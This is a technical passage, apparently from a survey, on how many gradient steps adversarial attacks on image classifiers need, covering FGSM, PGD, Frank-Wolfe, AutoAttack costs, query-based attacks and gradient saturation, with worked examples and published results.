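Montanari and Wu also cite a proof that trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer are not robust if they classify every training example correctly and the training set has at most about $\sqrt d$ examples. For CIFAR-10 images, $\sqrt d$ is about 55, while the actual training set has 50,000 examples.

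Daniely and Schacham tested the theory's estimate of the distance on trained networks. They trained networks of depth 2 to 8, with 100 units in each hidden layer, to tell even from odd MNIST digits, and scaled every image to a length of 28. According to the theory, an adversarial example should lie about 1 unit away. Gradient descent found one within a few units for most of the 1,000 images they tried, so the estimate is roughly the right order of magnitude even after training. But gradient descent took many steps, so the experiment does not show that the first gradient would have been enough.

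Bubeck and colleagues point out that networks trained on one-step attacks become fairly robust to them but remain vulnerable to attacks with more steps. Their theorems do not explain this because they apply only to untrained networks.

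## How many gradient steps an attack needs

If a classifier's logits are affine over the whole perturbation budget, an attacker can calculate the best perturbation from the gradients at the original image. Attacks on real networks iterate because units switch along the way, which changes the gradient. The number of steps depends on how much the gradient changes and on the attack's step-size rule.

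### Exact solutions for an affine classifier

For each wrong class $i$, let $m_i=z_y-z_i$ be the correct logit's lead over that class, and let $w_i$ be the gradient of $m_i$ with respect to the input. If the logits are affine, a perturbation $\delta$ changes this lead by exactly $w_i^{\top}\delta$. The best use of an $\ell_\infty$ budget $\varepsilon$ against class $i$, and the shortest $\ell_2$ perturbation that brings the lead to zero, are then

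$$\delta_\infty=-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i),\qquad \delta_2=-\frac{m_i}{\|w_i\|_2^2}\,w_i .$$

The $\ell_\infty$ solution is an FGSM step on $m_i$, and it lowers the lead by $\varepsilon\|w_i\|_1$. It remains optimal after clipping to the pixel range because each pixel contributes separately. The $\ell_2$ solution projects the image onto the hyperplane where the two logits are equal, which is $m_i/\|w_i\|_2$ away. DeepFool, a 2016 attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, calculates this distance for every wrong class and moves to the nearest hyperplane. If the network is not affine and the prediction has not changed, it repeats this from the new point.

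With $K$ classes, the exact solution takes $K-1$ gradients, which is 9 for CIFAR-10 and 999 for ImageNet. FGSM on the cross-entropy loss uses only one gradient, $-\sum_{i\ne y}p_iw_i$, which weights each wrong class by its probability. The step is exact for two classes, but with more classes it may be a compromise between several targets.

In the two-input example, the point (1, 0.5) has a margin of 1 and a margin gradient of (3, −1). The $\ell_2$ formula gives the step (−0.3, 0.1), of length 0.316. This step ends at (0.7, 0.6), which is in the same linear region and exactly on the decision boundary. No other part of the boundary is closer to (1, 0.5).

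FGSM with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 moves to (0.7, 0.8) instead. It crosses the kink at (0.75, 0.75), where the margin reaches 0. Beyond the kink the gradient is (1, 1), which is perpendicular to the step, so the rest of the step leaves the margin at 0 and the attack ends in a tie. The best point within the budget is (0.7, 0.7), which lies on the kink and has a margin of −0.1.

PGD finds this point with a step size of 0.1, because it computes a new gradient after crossing the kink:

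| Step | Point | Margin | Gradient of margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.5) | 1 | (3, −1) |
| 1 | (0.9, 0.6) | 0.6 | (3, −1) |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.7) | 0.2 | (3, −1) |
| 3 | (0.7, 0.8) | 0 | (1, 1) |
| 4 | (0.7, 0.7) | −0.1 | (1, 1) |
| 5 | (0.7, 0.6) | 0 | (3, −1) |
| 6 | (0.7, 0.7) | −0.1 | (1, 1) |

From the fourth step on, PGD jumps back and forth across the kink and reaches the best point only every other step. An attacker who keeps only the last point may lose an adversarial example the attack had already found.

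A few steps are also enough to attack large networks that were not trained to resist it. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, tried to make Inception V3, an ImageNet classifier, predict a randomly chosen wrong class with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05. FGSM succeeded on 1.2% of the images, and PGD succeeded on all of them, after 8.7 steps on average. On a small MNIST network with a budget of 0.3, FGSM succeeded on 21.5%, and PGD again succeeded on all, after 6.2 steps on average. Reaching a given class is harder than causing any error, so FGSM would succeed more often if any wrong class counted.

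### How the gradient grows at a fixed activation pattern

Even if no unit switches, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss changes during an attack. Consider an attacker who adds $\alpha$ times the raw gradient to the input at each step, without taking signs or enforcing a budget. To second order, the gradient at $x+\delta$ is $g+H\delta$, so each step multiplies the gradient by $I+\alpha H$. Let $v_i$ be the eigenvectors of $H$, $\lambda_i$ their eigenvalues and $\gamma_i=g^{\top}v_i$ the gradient's components along them. After $m$ steps, the gradient and the perturbation are

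$$g^{(m)}=\sum_i(1+\alpha\lambda_i)^m\,\gamma_iv_i,\qquad \delta^{(m)}=\sum_i\frac{(1+\alpha\lambda_i)^m-1}{\lambda_i}\,\gamma_iv_i .$$

*Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?* (Cheng, Xin and colleagues, 2022) derives these formulas and concludes that long attacks turn towards the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Suppose the gradient has equal components along two eigenvectors with eigenvalues 2 and 0.5, and the step size is 0.1. After 20 steps, these components have grown by factors of 38 and 2.7, and the angle between the gradient and the leading eigenvector has fallen from 45 degrees to 4. The total perturbation is 10 degrees from that eigenvector because it also includes the early steps.

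Inside a linear region, the gradient turns because it is a mixture of the vectors $w_i$, weighted by the probabilities of the wrong classes, and these weights change during the attack. One wrong class usually gains probability faster than the others, so its vector comes to dominate the mixture. Cheng and colleagues similarly describe the leading eigenvector as promoting the features of the second-best class. The perturbation also stays in the span of the $w_i$, which has at most $K-1$ dimensions.

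The formulas treat the eigenvalues as constant, although they depend on the class probabilities and therefore change during the attack. For two classes, the exact path is easy to calculate. Let $W$ be the squared length of the margin's gradient. With small steps, an attack that starts at margin $m_0$ reaches the decision boundary when the number of steps times the step size equals

$$\frac{m_0+e^{m_0}-1}{W}.$$

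For an attack starting from a margin of 1, the growth formula predicts 97% of the true distance by then. From a margin of 5, it predicts only 35%, because the curvature is far smaller at the starting point than later on.

The derivation also assumes that the perturbation does not significantly change the activation pattern. Cheng and colleagues assume this because they consider the real changes too chaotic to analyse. The assumption conflicts with the ExactLine counts, in which a change of only 1/255 per pixel took a CIFAR-10 image through about 46 linear pieces.

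The formulas were tested by comparing predicted and actual perturbations on 16 small ReLU networks trained adversarially on MNIST. For the fully connected networks, with and without skip connections, the average error was at most 5.5% of the perturbation's length with the cross-entropy loss and at most 12% with a squared-error loss. When the units were prevented from switching, the error fell below 0.05%.

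That last figure suggests the perturbations were very short. With the pattern fixed, the remaining error comes mainly from the changing curvature of softmax. This error is already 3% for an attack that moves the two-input example from a margin of 1 to its boundary. The test therefore supports the formulas for the beginning of an attack, but probably not over the distance needed to change a confident prediction.

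In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues ran up to 500 steps against three larger MNIST networks and found that the gradient and the perturbation grew roughly exponentially. They set no limit on the size of the perturbations, arguing that attacks used in training often stop before they reach the limit. Attacks used for evaluation usually reach it. In the ImageNet experiment by Chen and colleagues, the average size of the PGD perturbation was 0.049, and the limit was 0.05.

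### What normalised and sign steps change

Raw gradient steps make slow progress when the network is confident, because the loss gradient is then almost zero. According to the two-class formula, reaching the boundary takes 56 times as many steps from a margin of 5 as from a margin of 1, and about 8,100 times as many from a margin of 10. Dividing each gradient by its length makes the number of steps proportional to the distance to the boundary, so a margin of 10 takes only ten times as many steps as a margin of 1.

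A larger step size does not solve the problem for raw gradients. Chen and colleagues explain that raw-gradient PGD needs large steps to make progress at first, but these steps soon carry it out of the allowed set, and the projection then almost stops its progress. They therefore used normalised steps for PGD in their experiments.

Cheng and colleagues extend their analysis to normalised steps by rescaling the final perturbation to a length proportional to the number of steps. In this approximation, the perturbation is still parallel to the gradient for a short attack and to the leading eigenvector for a long one, but it no longer grows exponentially. They apply the same approximation to sign steps, though they acknowledge that the exact behaviour is complex.

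With two classes, the gradient keeps its direction inside a linear region, so ten sign steps of size $\varepsilon/10$ within one region reach the same point as FGSM, using 20 forward and backward passes instead of two. Sign-based PGD can improve on FGSM only if units switch on or off along the way or, with more than two classes, if the relative weights of the wrong classes in the gradient change enough to flip some of its signs.

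### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Chen and colleagues proved a convergence rate for an attack based on the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a method from 1956 for optimising within a convex set. Let $f$ be the loss that the attacker wants to minimise, such as the margin or the cross-entropy loss for a target class. At each step, the algorithm finds the point $v^t$ of the allowed set where the current linear approximation of $f$ is lowest, and moves part of the way towards it:

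$$v^t=x-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla f(x^t)\big),\qquad x^{t+1}=x^t+\gamma\,(v^t-x^t).$$

For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, $v^t$ is the corner that FGSM would choose, so a single step with $\gamma=1$ is FGSM. Every later point is an average of allowed points, so projection is unnecessary. Chen and colleagues also average the gradient over past steps (momentum).

They measure progress by the Frank-Wolfe gap, which is the largest decrease in $f$ that the current gradient predicts anywhere in the allowed set. A gap of zero means that, according to the gradient, no allowed move lowers $f$. After $T$ steps, the smallest gap so far is at most

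$$\sqrt{\frac{2C\,M D^2\,\big(f(x)-f^*\big)}{T}},$$

where $D$ is the Euclidean diameter of the allowed set, $f^*$ is the lowest value of $f$ in it, and $C$ is 3 without momentum. The constant $M$ limits how fast the gradient can change. Halving the bound takes four times as many steps.

The standard argument for PGD with raw gradients gives the same rate. With a step size of $1/M$, each step lowers $f$ by at least $M/2$ times the square of the distance moved. The total decrease cannot exceed $f(x)-f^*$, so the shortest of $T$ steps is at most $\sqrt{2(f(x)-f^*)/(MT)}$ long. This argument does not apply to sign steps of a fixed size, and Croce and Hein note in their AutoAttack paper that a fixed step size does not guarantee convergence even for convex problems.

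Such bounds are far too loose to predict the length of an attack. For a CIFAR-10 image with a budget of 8/255, $D^2$ is about 12. If $M$ is 200 and $f$ can fall by 5, the Frank-Wolfe bound guarantees a gap of 1 only after about 73,000 steps. That value of $M$ is similar to the largest Hessian eigenvalue that Yao and colleagues measured on test images. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the Frank-Wolfe attack succeeded after an average of 3.3 steps on MNIST and 4.8 on ImageNet. Even with a gap of zero, the attack may not have found the worst point in the budget, because the loss is not convex.

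For a ReLU network, the theorems do not apply at all, because no finite $M$ exists. Both require that

$$f(x')\le f(x)+\nabla f(x)^{\top}(x'-x)+\frac M2\|x'-x\|_2^2 .$$

Across the kink in the example, the margin's gradient jumps by a vector of length 2.8, however close together the two points are. $M$ must therefore be at least about 280 if the points are 0.01 apart, and at least about 2,800 if they are 0.001 apart. The inequality fails only at kinks where the slope along the path rises. Where the slope falls, $f$ ends up lower than the value predicted from the gradient, which helps the attacker.

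The two-input example has a kink of the harmful kind. The Frank-Wolfe gap is at least 0.1 at every point within the budget, so no number of steps could bring it to zero. At the best point, (0.7, 0.7), the software returns the gradient (1, 1), which predicts that lowering $x_2$ to 0.2 would reduce the margin by 0.5. The margin would actually rise by 0.6, from −0.1 to 0.5, because at (0.7, 0.2) $h_2$ is on and adds 1 to the margin, while $h_1$ has switched off, removing only 0.4. Just below the kink, the gradient (3, −1) also wrongly predicts that raising $x_2$ to 0.8 would reduce the margin by 0.1.

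Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the smoothness assumption does not hold for neural networks in general. They justify it by citing evidence that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother as a function of the weights, and argue that the same applies to the input. But at inference batch normalisation is an affine layer, so it can weaken the kinks but not remove them.

The theory also doesn't reliably predict the effect of momentum. A momentum coefficient of 0.9 raises $C$ from 3 to 21, which worsens the bound, but Chen and colleagues report that momentum speeds up the attack in practice. By contrast, *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) reports that plain Frank-Wolfe lowered accuracy more than both the momentum version and PGD on three types of model and two datasets. The paper suggests that the more elaborate variants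 did worse because their perturbations changed too few pixels.

### Step sizes and restarts

Large steps move an attack across its budget quickly but keep it from settling as close to a kink as small steps would. In the two-input example, PGD overshoots the best point by 0.1 with a step size of 0.1 and by 0.05 with a step size of 0.05. An attack can get both advantages by starting with large steps and then reducing them.

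Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD (APGD) reduces the step size according to how the loss changes, so the user sets only the number of steps. The step size starts at $2\varepsilon$, the full width of the budget. In a run of 100 steps, APGD checks progress after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 steps. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since the last check. After each halving, it continues from the best point so far. The step size can therefore fall from $2\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon/128$ during the run.

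On four defended networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, the loss in 1,000-step runs of momentum PGD levelled off below the value that APGD reached. This happened with each of seven fixed step sizes, mostly after only a few steps. The effect on robust accuracy was modest. On 43 defended models, the most successful fixed-step version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84% with the cross-entropy loss, and APGD left 54.00%. For these models the choice of loss mattered more than the step schedule. A loss based on differences between logits, which avoids the vanishing gradients of confident networks, reduced the two averages to 50.47% and 48.53%.

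A restart repeats the attack from another point within the budget, where different units are on and the gradient may lead to a different part of the decision boundary. The number of passes grows in proportion to the number of restarts. Croce and Hein mention an evaluation that used 180 restarts of 200 steps, or 72,000 passes per image, and measured a robust accuracy of 52.81%. AutoAttack gave 52.84% for the same model with at most about a seventh as many passes.

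Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, reduced this cost by learning from earlier restarts. Their attack builds on a method that chooses random weights for the logits and takes a few steps to increase the weighted sum, which gives a varied set of starting points. On 11 defended models, the weights that led to successful attacks were not evenly distributed, and each model had its own bias. The attack therefore records which weights worked in the first restart and favors similar ones later. Within each restart of $N$ steps, the step size falls along a cosine curve:

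$$\alpha_t=\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\Big(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{N}\Big).$$

The attack by Liu and colleagues also stops working on images that are unlikely to be misclassified. When they gave every image 2,000 steps, the images that were eventually misclassified tended to have high losses long before. At each restart, the attack drops a growing share of the images with the lowest losses and spends the remaining steps on the others. On nearly 50 defended models, it gave a lower robust accuracy than existing methods in every case, with about a tenth of the iterations on average. Dropping an image too early can only make the model look more robust than it is, so the results are still valid upper bounds on robust accuracy.

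### What AutoAttack costs

A PGD evaluation with 20 to 100 steps takes 40 to 200 passes per image. AutoAttack takes far more for an image that withstands it, because it runs four attacks in succession. Two are versions of APGD with different losses. FAB looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and Square Attack changes random square patches without using gradients. The settings that Croce and Hein give lead to the following totals:

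| Attack | Runs and iterations | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy loss | 1 run of 100 | 200 |
| APGD, targeted loss | 9 runs of 100, one per target class | 1,800 |
| FAB, targeted | 9 runs of 100, one per target class | at least 1,800 |
| Square Attack | 5,000 forward passes | 5,000 |
| Total | | at least 8,800 |

The measurements by Scionis and colleagues suggest a slightly higher total. Their counts appear to be averages over all images, since they rise by about 96 passes for each percentage point of robust accuracy, from about 190 for models with none. An image that survives all four attacks therefore takes about 9,800 passes. An extra forward pass in each FAB iteration to check the new point would explain most of the difference from 8,800. Evaluating a model that withstood every attack would take about 98 million passes for the CIFAR-10 test set, rather than the 76 million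 that the highest average suggests.

Most of these passes change the result very little on typical CIFAR-10 models. For a model by Carmon and colleagues, the first 200 passes give a robust accuracy of 61.74%, the targeted APGD runs alone give 59.54%, and the whole suite gives 59.53%. Square Attack and FAB are included mainly for models on which APGD fails. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, for example, robust accuracy is 90.57% after both versions of APGD, but 88.56% after Square Attack alone.

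Evaluators can use fewer passes by shortening the runs, but the results are somewhat less accurate. For example, the reduced evaluation in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* gave robust accuracies about half a percentage point higher than those on the public leaderboard.

Scionis and colleagues instead chose how many passes to give each attack. On 17 defended models, they recorded how each attack's perturbations shrank as it used more passes. A greedy algorithm then repeatedly assigned more passes to whichever attack would improve most per pass. It gave some attacks only 100 or 200 passes, because running them longer rarely helped.

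They tested the resulting ensembles on 13 other models. In the $\ell_2$ norm, an ensemble limited to 4,000 passes gave a robust accuracy at least as low as AutoAttack's on all 13, although AutoAttack used up to about 7,000. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, AutoAttack remained stronger on most models, by 0.2 percentage points on average, even when the ensemble had 12,000 passes. The ensembles were tuned to find small perturbations at every budget, which puts them at a disadvantage when compared at a single budget.

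An evaluator who only wants to know whether a new model is more robust than an old one can often stop early, because more passes can only lower the measured robustness. If the new model's measured robustness after 4,000 passes is already lower than the old model's after 12,000, the evaluator can reject the new model without running the rest.

### Reusing activations between steps

An attack feeds almost the same image through the network at successive steps. Hou, Gao and Liu (2025), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, measured how much each layer's activations changed between steps of an attack on an 18-layer residual network for CIFAR-10. The changes shrank rapidly after the first few steps, and how fast they shrank varied by layer. They were smaller in an adversarially trained network than in an ordinary one.

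Their method, Spiking-PGD, uses this similarity to skip some of the computation. A linear layer $A$ with input $a_t$ at step $t$ satisfies

$$A(a_t)=A(a_{t-1})+A(a_t-a_{t-1}),$$

so its new output is the old one plus a correction. Computing the correction in full takes as much work as computing the layer again. The method saves work by leaving it out whenever the relative change in the layer's input is below a threshold, and reusing the stored output. Small changes that the method omits at several successive steps can add up, so a higher threshold saves more but makes the forward pass less accurate.

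Reusing a stored output also breaks the backward pass, because the software has no record connecting that output to the current image. Hou and colleagues therefore substitute an approximate gradient for the missing one, which preserves most of the reduction in forward-pass computation. They report stronger attacks than existing methods on image and graph data with the same amount of computation. In adversarial training, they obtained comparable results with 30% of the original computation.

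Running fewer full steps is a special case of this approach, in which every layer is computed up to some step and none after it. The best allocation of the same computation across layers and steps is therefore at least as good as stopping early. Finding that allocation exactly is impractical, since 20 steps and 18 layers allow $2^{360}$ combinations. The single threshold is simpler but isn't guaranteed to find the best one.

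### What attacks pay without gradients

An attacker who can only send images to a model and read its outputs has to estimate the gradient from those outputs. In this setting each forward pass is a query. Changing one pixel value at a time in both directions takes 536,406 queries for a single gradient of a 299-by-299 colour image. Chen and colleagues use random directions $u_j$ instead:

$$\hat g=\frac1{2hb}\sum_{j=1}^{b}\big(f(x+hu_j)-f(x-hu_j)\big)\,u_j .$$

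If $f$ is the margin and no kink lies between the two points, the difference divided by $2h$ is exactly the slope along $u_j$, whatever $h$ is. The only error in the gradient estimate then comes from using too few directions. With $n$ random directions in $d$ dimensions, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about $1/\sqrt{1+d/n}$. With 25 directions for an image of this size, the cosine is only 0.01.

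In the $\ell_2$ norm, an attacker can compensate for a poor gradient estimate with a longer perturbation. If the budget is $\kappa$ times the distance to the decision boundary, a cosine of $1/\kappa$ between the estimate and the true gradient is enough, which takes about $d/(\kappa^2-1)$ directions. For $\kappa=5$ and $d=268{,}203$, this is about 22,000 queries, at two per direction. The calculation assumes that the gradient is constant, but it gives the right order of magnitude. The $\ell_\infty$ attack by Chen and colleagues on Inception V3 needed about 15,100 queries per image on average and succeeded on 98.4% of images. With gradients, the same kind of attack took 4.8 steps, or about ten passes.

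Two earlier query attacks did worse in the same test, averaging more than 26,000 queries with success rates of 88% and 72%. The theorem for the query version guarantees the same convergence rate as with gradients only if the attacker uses $Td$ directions in each of $T$ steps. Five steps would require 6.7 million directions in total.

Some systems return only the predicted class. An attacker can then start from an image that the model already misclassifies, find a point on the decision boundary by binary search, and test random directions around it. From each answer, the attacker learns only which side of the boundary the new point is on. If the boundary is flat there, as it is inside a linear region, the attacker can still estimate the gradient by multiplying each direction by +1 or −1, depending on the side, and averaging the results. Reaching the same accuracy takes $\pi/2$ (about 1.57)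 times as many random directions as it would with exact slopes.

Most of the additional queries are used to find the boundary and follow it back towards the original image. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) reports that the Boundary Attack, the first attack of this kind, needed more than 100,000 queries to find minimal perturbations reliably on datasets as large as ImageNet. Later attacks reduced this number by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

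## When the gradient vanishes or misleads

An attack can fail even when the network has adversarial examples well within the budget. One cause is saturation: when a network is very confident, its cross-entropy loss is so flat that rounding distorts the gradient or erases it. Another is switching: a step turns some units on or off, so the gradient at the start no longer describes the end. Lee and Chandrakasan measured both in 2020, mostly on networks that nobody had trained to resist attacks. (Their paper also covers networks that only need more PGD steps, for which it chooses starting points by curvature.)

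### How larger logits hide the gradient

Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant $c$ leaves every prediction unchanged. With two classes, a margin $m$ and a margin gradient $w$, the loss and its derivatives inside a linear region become

$$L=\log(1+e^{-cm}),\qquad \nabla L=-\frac{c}{1+e^{cm}}\,w,\qquad H=\frac{c^2e^{cm}}{(1+e^{cm})^2}\,ww^{\top}.$$

For a correctly classified input, all three shrink roughly as $e^{-cm}$ once $cm$ is large. At the point (1, 0.5) in the two-input example, $m$ is 1 and $w$ is (3, −1):

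| Scaled margin | Loss | Length of input gradient | Largest eigenvalue of $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.850 | 1.97 |
| 10 | $4.5\times10^{-5}$ | $1.4\times10^{-3}$ | 0.045 |
| 100 | $3.7\times10^{-44}$ | $1.2\times10^{-41}$ | $3.7\times10^{-39}$ |

In exact arithmetic, FGSM would take the same step in all three cases, because it uses only the signs of the gradient's entries. But the smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about $1.4\times10^{-45}$, and some processors round numbers below about $10^{-38}$ to zero. If the whole gradient becomes zero, FGSM leaves the image unchanged, and PGD stays at its starting point.

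The computed gradient can point in the wrong direction long before it vanishes. The software computes the probabilities using the sum of 1 and $e^{-cm}$, which rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic once the scaled margin exceeds about 16.6. The correct class then has probability 1, so its logit gets zero weight in the gradient, while the wrong class keeps its small positive weight. If the scaled margin in the example is 20, the true loss gradient is a multiple of (−3, 1), but the software returns a multiple of (0, 1), the gradient of the second logit alone. With a budget of 0.3, FGSM changes only $x_2$ and moves to (1, 0.8). This reduces the unscaled margin from 1 to 0.7, whereas the correct step would reduce it to 0.

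Margins of this size occur in ordinary networks. Lee and Chandrakasan trained a network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers on CIFAR-10, without regularisation, and attacked it with FGSM at 8/255. The average margin was 7.2 where the attack succeeded and 18.7 where it failed, and the average gradient length was 2.07 where it succeeded and 0.034 where it failed. Many of the images on which the attack failed had a loss below $10^{-8}$, which corresponds to a margin above about 18. For one image with a loss of zero, moving along the gradient did not raise the loss even at a distance of 16/255, but moving along the gradient of a separately trained network raised it easily.

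Defensive distillation, an early defence, produced saturation on a larger scale. It divides the logits by a "temperature" such as 100 during training and omits the division afterwards, so the network learns logits about 100 times as large. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* found that the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average without distillation and 482 with it. Most wrong-class probabilities rounded to zero, and L-BFGS stopped without making progress. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) shrank the softmax inputs again and made two other small changes to a standard attack. The modified attack reached the chosen target class on 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

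### Losses that keep their gradient

The simplest remedy is to divide the logits by a constant $T$ before computing the loss. This brings the probabilities back into a range that the computer can represent, but with more than two classes it also changes the direction of the gradient. If $T$ is very large, all classes have almost the same probability, and the attack lowers the correct logit relative to the average of the others rather than the largest of them. On the small CIFAR-10 network, FGSM at 4/255 left an accuracy of 19.5%. When Lee and Chandrakasan repeated the attack with rescaled logits on the images still classified correctly, the accuracy fell to 13.8% with $T=10$ but only to 15.4% with $T=100$.

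Another option is to take steps that reduce the loss for a wrong class $t$. For a confident network, this loss is large and its gradient is almost exactly the gradient of $z_y-z_t$, with no small factor in front. In the example with a margin of 100, the loss for the second class is 100 and its gradient is (300, −100). Lee and Chandrakasan got the lowest accuracy, 10.8%, by choosing the second most likely class. A random wrong class gave 14.6% and the least likely class 17.6%, presumably because its decision boundary is usually farther away.

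A margin loss, $\max_{i\ne y}z_i-z_y$, avoids softmax. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* compared seven objectives for reaching a chosen class, using an attack that minimizes the size of the perturbation plus a constant times the objective. On MNIST with random target classes, the average $\ell_2$ distance in one typical configuration of the attack was 3.47 with the logit margin and 4.35 with cross-entropy. Three of the objectives based on probabilities succeeded on only 44% to 55% of the images.

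The paper attributes the difference to the near-linearity of the logits. Along the line from an image to its adversarial example, the target logit's correlation with distance was above 0.9, so the probability follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at the start. The average gradient of the cross-entropy objective was about one millionth near the original image and one half at the closest adversarial example. A constant large enough to start the attack is therefore far too large by the end, when it makes the objective outweigh the size of the perturbation. When Lee and Chandrakasan replaced the margin with cross-entropy in this attack, its success rate on the small CIFAR-10 network fell from 100% to 88.6%, and the images on which it failed had zero loss.

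The margin loss still grows with the scale of the logits, which can matter to an attack that uses the gradient's length. Croce and Hein remove the scale by dividing by another difference of logits. Their difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss is

$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{\max_{i\ne y}z_i-z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For the logits 4, 2 and 1, with the first class correct, it is −2/3, and multiplying the logits by ten changes nothing. If the logits become 2, 3 and 1, the prediction is wrong and the loss is 0.5. The formula needs at least three classes.

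The denominator also changes the direction of the gradient, because the loss rises when the gap between the second- and third-largest logits grows. On the 43 defended models from the step-size comparison, the margin loss and DLR were about equally effective on average with fixed-step PGD. But on individual models, the margin loss was up to 21 percentage points worse and never more than 5 points better. The FAB attack also avoids the scaling problem. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) proves that multiplying the logits by a constant does not change the attack's result, since it uses only the differences between logits and the gradients of those differences.

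Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, keep the cross-entropy loss but rescale the logits before every step. An earlier version of their method divides the logits by the current gap between the two largest, so the gap is always 1 going into softmax. The new version chooses the gap that maximizes the length of the relevant part of the gradient. With two classes, this gap solves $t=1+e^{-t}$, which gives about 1.28.

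On one CIFAR-10 model with 81.3% clean accuracy, the rescaling lowered robust accuracy after 100 steps of PGD from 79.12% with plain cross-entropy to 40.12%. The ordinary margin loss gave 40.07%, and AutoAttack gave 39.77%. Croce and Hein had already found that, on a model trained by the same method, almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and that dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make PGD effective.

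On the other 14 CIFAR-10 models that Yu and colleagues tested at 8/255 or a similar $\ell_\infty$ budget, the rescaled loss lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 3.2 points more than cross-entropy did. They attribute the difference to smaller rounding errors. This explanation is less convincing here, because rescaling also changes how much weight each wrong class receives, which could help even in exact arithmetic. As an image approaches the decision boundary, its margin falls below 1, so dividing by the margin enlarges the logits and concentrates the gradient on the wrong class with the largest logit.

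### Units that switch during the step

Lee and Chandrakasan also found that when FGSM moved an image by 8/255, 7.73% of the ReLU units in the small CIFAR-10 network switched on or off, and 20.60% of the max-pooling windows selected a different entry. In a wide random network with one hidden layer, switching 7.73% of the units would change the gradient by about 39% of its length, if the jumps had random signs. The change could be larger in the CIFAR-10 network because it has more layers and uses max pooling.

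A unit that is off contributes nothing to the gradient, even if a tiny change to the input would turn it on. In the two-input example, both hidden units are off throughout a region that includes (0.2, 0.4), so the logits are constant there, the margin is −0.5 and its gradient is zero. If the second class is correct, the attacker needs to raise the margin above zero, but FGSM leaves the input unchanged, whichever loss it uses. Rescaling the logits would not help, since they would still be constant.

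Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced a method that can get an attack moving again. They run the forward pass as usual, but replace a troublesome layer with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. For a ReLU, this can be the softplus function, $\frac1\alpha\log(1+e^{\alpha t})$, whose derivative is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha t}}.$$

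The derivative rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so it is slightly less than one half for a unit just below its threshold and almost zero for a unit far below it. The attack therefore partly accounts for units that may soon switch.

With $\alpha=10$, the hidden units at (0.2, 0.4) get weights of 0.018 and 0.119 instead of zero. The smoothed gradient of the margin is (0.26, −0.22), so FGSM with a budget of 0.3 moves to (0.5, 0.1). There the second unit is on, the margin is 0.3, and the attack succeeds.

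Smoothing also helps at kinks. At (0.7, 0.7), the best point in the earlier PGD example, the ordinary gradient is (1, 1), which wrongly implies that lowering $x_2$ would help. The smoothed gradient is (1.98, −0.02), close to the average of the gradients on the two sides. An attack that takes steps proportional to the smoothed gradient would hardly change $x_2$, but one that uses only the gradient's sign would still move $x_2$ by the full step size.

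In the backward pass, Lee and Chandrakasan replaced max pooling with the fifth root of the sum of the entries' fifth powers. If two entries are 1 and 0.9, ordinary max pooling sends the whole gradient to the first, while this substitute gives the second 66% as much as the first. Athalye and colleagues warn that attacks using such deliberately inexact gradients often need more steps. These gradients can also weaken an attack. On a 28-layer CIFAR-10 network, one substitute for the ReLU raised the accuracy under a randomised form of FGSM from 20.8% to 23.7%.

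In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) tested softplus in the backward pass of a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet. It lowered accuracy under a one-step attack from 16.9% to 12.9% for an ordinarily trained network, and from 48.7% to 48.0% for an adversarially trained one. Smoother gradients may also help an attacker who cannot see the target network. *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability* (2023) found that restoring gradients cut off by ReLU and max pooling made adversarial examples more likely to fool other networks.

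### Which correction matters more

Lee and Chandrakasan compared the two corrections on eight networks trained without regularisation, using an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. They corrected saturation by targeting the second most likely class, and switching by smoothing the backward pass. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Dataset and network | FGSM | FGSM, saturation corrected | FGSM, switching corrected | FGSM, both | PGD | PGD, both |
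|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small | 19.50 | 10.79 | 18.41 | 8.74 | 2.55 | 1.67 |
| CIFAR-10, small with batch normalisation | 28.66 | 9.93 | 26.92 | 6.89 | 6.26 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10, 28-layer | 21.90 | 11.34 | 15.87 | 5.94 | 0.02 | 0 |
| SVHN, small with batch normalisation | 28.60 | 23.81 | 24.35 | 19.10 | 2.80 | 2.38 |
| SVHN, 28-layer | 49.74 | 45.46 | 39.69 | 34.30 | 4.06 | 3.69 |
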